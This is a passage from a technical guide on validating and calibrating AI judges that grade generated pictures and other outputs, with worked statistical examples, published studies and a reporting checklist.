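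A split can also follow social groups. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe, using raters from 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models were acceptable substitutes for a rater drawn from the whole pool, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, was acceptable in every group. The other three all failed as substitutes for Latinx raters.

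### The alternative annotator test

Since people don't always agree with the majority either, a fair test compares the judge with individual people. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues does so by removing each person in turn:

1. At least three people and the judge grade the same outputs.
2. Set one person aside. For each output, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the person set aside. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
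3. Count the outputs on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
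5. Repeat this for every person, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge and Ann grade 100 pictures of cups and give the same verdict on 70. On the other 30, the two remaining people split on 10, agree with the judge on 8 and agree with Ann on 12. The judge therefore does at least as well as Ann on 88 pictures, and Ann does at least as well as the judge on 92. The judge doesn't win with an allowance of 0.1 (p is about 0.09), but it does with an allowance of 0.2 (p is below 0.001).

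A pass means that the judge is close enough to a person to be worth using given the saving, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person. The choice of ε can decide the result. Across Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

Two of the datasets involved pictures. In one, six trained annotators scored features of skin lesions that can indicate melanoma. In the other, crowd workers described tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Four models from 2024 did both tasks without solved examples:

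| Model | Lesions: correlation with people | Lesions: share of people beaten | Tangrams: similarity to people's descriptions | Tangrams: share of people beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 17% | 0.79 | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 100% | 0.77 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% | 0.78 | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 67% | 0.78 | 16% |

Two models passed on the lesions and one on the tangrams. The models scored almost the same on the conventional measures, but on the lesions the number of annotators a model passed against ranged from none to all six. The overall lesion score also doesn't show that all four models passed on features of colour but struggled with features of shape, such as symmetry. Neither task involved grading generated pictures.

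To test a panel in this way, the developer treats the panel's combined verdict as the verdict of a single judge. Testing the best single member is also worthwhile, because Calderon and colleagues found that combining models and prompts was no better than giving one model a few solved examples.

### Do people agree enough to check against?

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every output, which is often impractical. The newer test from Omar and colleagues drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much the agreement among the labels changes. If R is the agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha) and R′ is the agreement after the replacement, the judge passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that

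R′ > R − 0.1 × (1 − R)

The judge may therefore increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.6, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

With a standard prompt, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95. One of the datasets, made up of small photographs, has known right answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

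The figures for human agreement are more worrying. The last column shows what happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the people:

| Task | Agreement among people | Agreement with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Rating captions of photographs | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recognising facial expressions | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Choosing between generated pictures | 0.12 | 0.14 |
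| Choosing between generated videos | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Choosing between synthetic voices | 0.01 | 0.02 |

No model passed on the captions, where people agreed so closely that even a small loss made a model fail. In the last two rows, people hardly agreed at all, so a judge has almost no consensus to match. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2.

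People can agree more closely than this about generated media. The five experts who compared videos for *RAVEN-Eval* reached 0.71. If people barely agree, the developer can use trained raters, ask narrower questions or allow ties before concluding that the judges are at fault. Neither test can reveal a mistake that the judge and the people both make.

### Correcting a biased pass rate

Even a panel that agrees well with people can give a misleading total. Let sensitivity be the share of good pictures that the panel passes, and specificity the share of bad pictures that it fails. The pictures it passes are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it misses:

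observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a panel passes 60% of 10,000 pictures, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Of the 6,000 pictures that passed, about 1,600 are bad. The formula doesn't show which ones, so it can correct a generator's score but not a decision about a particular picture.

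This panel agrees with people on 82% of pictures and has a kappa of 0.64. It counts as reliable by the thresholds in the first section, but it overstates the pass rate by 14 percentage points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the generator's true rate. The panel above overestimates true rates below about 86% and underestimates higher ones. It also shrinks the differences between generators, so two with true rates of 50% and 60% would score 62.5% and 69%.

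Both error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected figure is uncertain. With labels on 100 good and 100 bad pictures, the 95% interval around the corrected 46% is about eight points either way. Having the panel grade more pictures would hardly narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. The best division of 200 labels in this example is about 142 bad pictures and 58 good ones, which narrows the interval by only half a point on each side.

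*MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found these errors in text grading. It tested five judges on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians had said yes to 77%, and GPT-5's rate was almost 19 points lower. The largest open models were too generous. They recognised nearly all the criteria that an answer met, but also marked many unmet criteria as met. The project chose gpt-oss-120b, which was 3.8 points too strict, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better calibrated judge.

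The correction can also fail if the panel's error rates differ between generators. In Bhatnagar's study, Qwen3-VL passed 35% of the bad pictures that another model had picked and 19% of those from the trained generator. Correcting both scores with one pooled error rate would give 73.5% for the picked pictures and 72.7% for the trained generator. People's scores were 70.4% and 75.9%, so the pooled correction would rank the two in the wrong order. Each generator needs its own labelled sample unless there is evidence that the panel's error rates are similar across generators.

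### Combining a few human labels with many machine verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct the total. The panel grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the developer uses the sample to measure how far off the panel is:

estimate = panel's average + average of (human label − panel's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the panel passes 60% of the 10,000 pictures. On a random sample of 200, it passes 61% and people pass 47%. The panel's pass rate is 14 points too high on the sample, so the estimate of people's pass rate for all the pictures is 60% minus 14 points, or 46%. The same method works for separate criteria, with pass and fail coded as 1 and 0, and for average scores from 1 to 5.

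A refinement gives the panel less weight if its verdicts follow people's only loosely, so that a poor panel can't make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. For the panel in this example, calculation gives these 95% margins with 200 randomly chosen labels:

| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±8.0 |
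| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.7 |
| The same, with the best weight for the panel | ±5.2 |

The correction for sensitivity and specificity does worse here than ignoring the panel, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. The difference is much larger with weak judges. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best prediction-powered methods.

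The correction still works when the labelled pictures come from an earlier batch with more good ones, or when the developer deliberately included extra bad ones, as long as the panel's two error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in these cases, but it is the better choice when the labelled pictures are a random sample of those being graded.

Human labels remain necessary in either case. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated the most labels a judge can save. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example ρ is 0.66, so 200 labels are worth at most about 350. Saving 90% of the labels would require a ρ of at least about 0.95.

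Their main result is that if the judge is no better at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments with text, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when the strongest judges graded much weaker models. It is harder to say whether a judge is "better" than an image generator, since they perform different tasks, but the limit set by ρ applies to any medium.

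Dorner and colleagues also explain why high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of outputs, its score for a generator could be up to ten points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could reverse two generators whose true scores are almost 20 points apart. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of a general-knowledge test correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the order of the ten best models, because a better model loses marks whenever it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong.

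### Ranking without human labels

Under some conditions, a panel can rank generators correctly even if nobody knows how accurate it is. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass/fail grades, one judge is enough if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every generator. A generator with a higher true pass rate then also gets a higher observed pass rate, so the order is right even if the scores are wrong. If judges may treat their own outputs differently, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four generators.

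With three or more levels, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a judge scores pictures from 1 to 3 and gives a 3 to every picture that deserves a 2, but makes no other mistakes. One generator's pictures all deserve a 2. For another generator, 70% of the pictures deserve a 3 and the rest deserve a 1, so its true average is 2.4. The judge gives the first generator an average of 3 and the second 2.4, which reverses their true order. You can't tell from the scores alone whether the judge overrates middling pictures or the first generator is excellent.

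Vossler and colleagues recommend recalculating the ranking under a range of assumptions about the judges' accuracy. On text benchmarks, the ranking was stable for science questions and summaries but not for competition mathematics. Pass/fail grading makes a ranking without labels more defensible, but it requires equal error rates, a condition Qwen3-VL did not meet in Bhatnagar's study.

### A panel calibrated against doctors

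Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used most of these checks in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. Ten models diagnosed patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg from their notes, laboratory results and scans. For 300 cases, two specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis and then scored one model's answer. Having specialists score every answer was impractical, so a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored them all from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged the three judges' scores. The judges saw only the answer and the reference, not the scans, so they were grading text.

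To see how well doctors would do at the same job, a second group of specialists scored 30 of the answers with the same limited information. The table compares the judges and this group with the original specialists:

| Criterion | Rank correlation, judges | Rank correlation, second group | Weighted kappa, judges | Weighted kappa, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
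| Other diagnoses considered | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The judges did at least as well as the doctors on every measure, but there were only 30 cases, so each of the doctors' correlations has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The judges' lead is also much smaller on kappa, partly because they were about one point stricter than the specialists on average.

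To correct the strictness, the researchers used isotonic regression, which finds the best conversion from the judge's scores to the specialists' while ensuring that raising the judge's score never lowers the converted score. They fitted a separate conversion for each judge and criterion, using the 300 expert scores of models and 30 expert scores of diagnoses that the hospital's own doctors had made on the ward. Calibrating each judge separately can make even a poor one useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, in theory, a pass/fail judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. That result assumes that errors are independent and that each judge's accuracy is known exactly.

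The conversion removed the average difference but also compressed the scores, because it raised them towards a maximum of 5. The gap between the best and worst contestants fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues published both sets of scores, so readers can see this effect of calibration.

All three judges ranked GPT-5.1 first and the ward diagnoses last, and none favoured its own maker's models, although all three judges were also among the models being graded. The comparison between the models and the ward is less reliable than the comparison among models, because only 30 of the 330 calibration scores were of ward diagnoses. If the judges were unusually harsh on brief hospital notes, the shared conversion would correct little of it. The reference diagnoses were also open to doubt. When senior specialists reviewed 20 cases on which the models and the first specialists disagreed most,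 their conclusions tended to favour the models.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the grading and to see how far the result depends on the panel. For the three-cups panel, with invented figures where the examples above don't supply them, a report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 unfiltered pictures from one generator |
| Judges | Three models, with makers, exact versions and dates. One shares a maker with the generator |
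| Prompts | Full text and checklist, picture size, crops and settings |
| Voting rule | Majority on each question, and a picture must pass all six |
| Human labels | 200 random pictures, three people each, Krippendorff's alpha 0.81 |
| Agreement with people | Kappa 0.64 overall, 0.86 for colour and 0.43 for counting |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.70 |
| Independence | 1.9 effective votes from three judges |
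| Pass rate | 60% before correction, 46% after it (95% interval 41 to 51%) |
| Unresolved | 300 pictures on which at least two judges answered "can't tell" |

If the panel also grades video or sound, report separate agreement figures for each medium, because good agreement with people on pictures is no evidence of good agreement on voices. Each criterion needs its own figures for the same reason. This panel is not reliable for counting, whatever its overall kappa.

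The report should name the correction method and state which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. An interval based only on the number of pictures graded leaves out the uncertainty in the human labels, which is usually larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the compared models shared a calibration and, if they did, justifying that choice. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can reverse their ranking.

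Unresolved cases include ties, refusals, failed requests and outputs on which people had no majority. In the example, the 300 unresolved pictures could move the pass rate by up to three points, so anyone reporting the rate should say how they counted them. In the hospital study, the Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases, mostly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time. Their average scores cover only the cases they answered. Bassett and colleagues published the response rate beside each score, so a hospital can see that about a third of its patients would have received no answer.
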